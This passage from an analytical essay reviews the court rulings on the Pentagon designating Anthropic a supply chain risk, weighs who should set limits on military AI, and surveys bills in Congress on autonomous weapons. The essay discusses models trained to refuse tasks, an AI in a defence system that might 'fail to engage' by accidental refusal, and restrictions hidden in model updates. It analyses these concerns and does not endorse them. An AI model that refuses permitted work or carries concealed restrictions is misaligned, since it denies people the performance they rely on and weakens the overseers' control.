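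In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulation even if the supplier means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on what the company does and "not why".

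### Why both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which makes sense because the two courts applied different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Lin applied a law that requires an adversary, while the appeals court applied one that covers anyone. The surviving designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may still use it.

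The two courts' factual findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that public criticism was a main reason for the measures she reviewed. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The findings don't formally contradict each other because the courts reviewed different orders, but the same officials issued those orders within a week. Lin's explanation is more convincing for the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which Hegseth announced in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance". A ban limited to the Pentagon's own work is easier to explain as a buyer rejecting a product because it dislikes the terms.

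The appeals court and Lin also treated the question about Venezuela differently. The court counted a dispute over an overseas operation, apparently the Maduro raid, as a reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that nobody had identified any step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use in the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he didn't object to that use.

For a weapon, the most important disagreement is about the next version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had found that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon tests it before use. She saw nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss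 a hidden restriction. Her objection is good, but finding a restriction the day before the military needed the new version would be of little help.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

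A company that sells the Pentagon a database and blocks bulk copying illustrates her concern, because it also controls what its product does. The statute offers some protection by requiring the secretary to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But judges defer heavily to such findings when national security is involved. In April, the same three judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the military's need to obtain AI during a war, and refused to suspend the designation.

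Neither court decided whether Claude may help to intercept a missile. Lin's account of the talks includes Michael's claim about a real-time call but doesn't connect it with a missile. The appeals court wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk, that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", which could describe an interceptor. But Anthropic had offered to permit missile defence, so it had no evident reason to train Claude to refuse such work. An accidental refusal is more plausible, and could happen with any supplier's model.

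On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

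### Who is best placed to decide?

Suppliers know most about how their models fail. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That knowledge should count in deciding whether Claude can be trusted to pick a target. But it is not enough to decide how many mistaken shots are worth risking to save a city, and nobody elected Amodei to make that decision. His successor could also drop the limits, or add worse ones.

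In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He is right about individual operations, where a company veto would be dangerous. His argument is weaker against terms that a company announces before the sale, because the Pentagon can reject them and buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

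The Pentagon has a better claim than a supplier does to decide how to fight. It knows the threats, and its leaders answer to an elected president. But where the law sets no limit, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves the Pentagon to limit itself, and most of the American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the next secretary can rewrite the directive that requires it.

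The Pentagon's public assurances are even easier to change. In February its spokesman said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. Taken literally, that might rule out the automatic interceptor Michael had described to Amodei, unless writing the rules beforehand counts as human involvement. Officials could clarify the statement, but they could also withdraw the clarification soon afterward.

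Congress can bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. In February, in a passage Albergotti quoted, the legal publication Lawfare objected that the rules for military AI were emerging from "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". It argued that Congress should write them. A law would apply equally to Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models, so a cautious company would not lose its contract to a less cautious one. It would also stay in force after the officials and executives negotiating that winter had left their jobs.

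Congress is slow, however, and often learns late about what it is supposed to regulate. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, at first without a court's approval, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. The executive can also stretch a law's wording. If Henderson is right, the Pentagon did this with the 2018 statute it used against Anthropic, so a new law on autonomous weapons would need terms defined more tightly than that statute's "manipulate".

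Several members of Congress have tried to set limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without a person's authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These bans are close to Anthropic's two limits. An ICBM carries nobody, so a ban on unauthorised killing should not affect most interceptions. The Vanguard USA mentions another Senate bill, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. For the fiscal 2027 defence act, the Senate committee's main proposal on autonomy and nuclear weapons was a ban on letting AI decide to launch them, which would not affect a non-nuclear interceptor.

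These proposals leave open the hardest question in Michael's scenario, which is whether software may fire at a rocket before anyone knows where it is going. Congress could answer that without making battlefield decisions. It could permit automatic fire at uncrewed missiles, forbid automatic fire at people, and require the Pentagon to report any change in the rules for boost-phase shots. Officers would still write the rules of engagement. Suppliers would have to disclose what they train their models to refuse and how often the models fail in tests, but would have no say over a particular shot.

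Congress's slowness is less of a drawback here than it would be for most AI policy. The Space Force plans only to demonstrate orbital interceptors in 2028, so Congress has at least one more annual defence bill in which to decide what the interceptors may shoot at.
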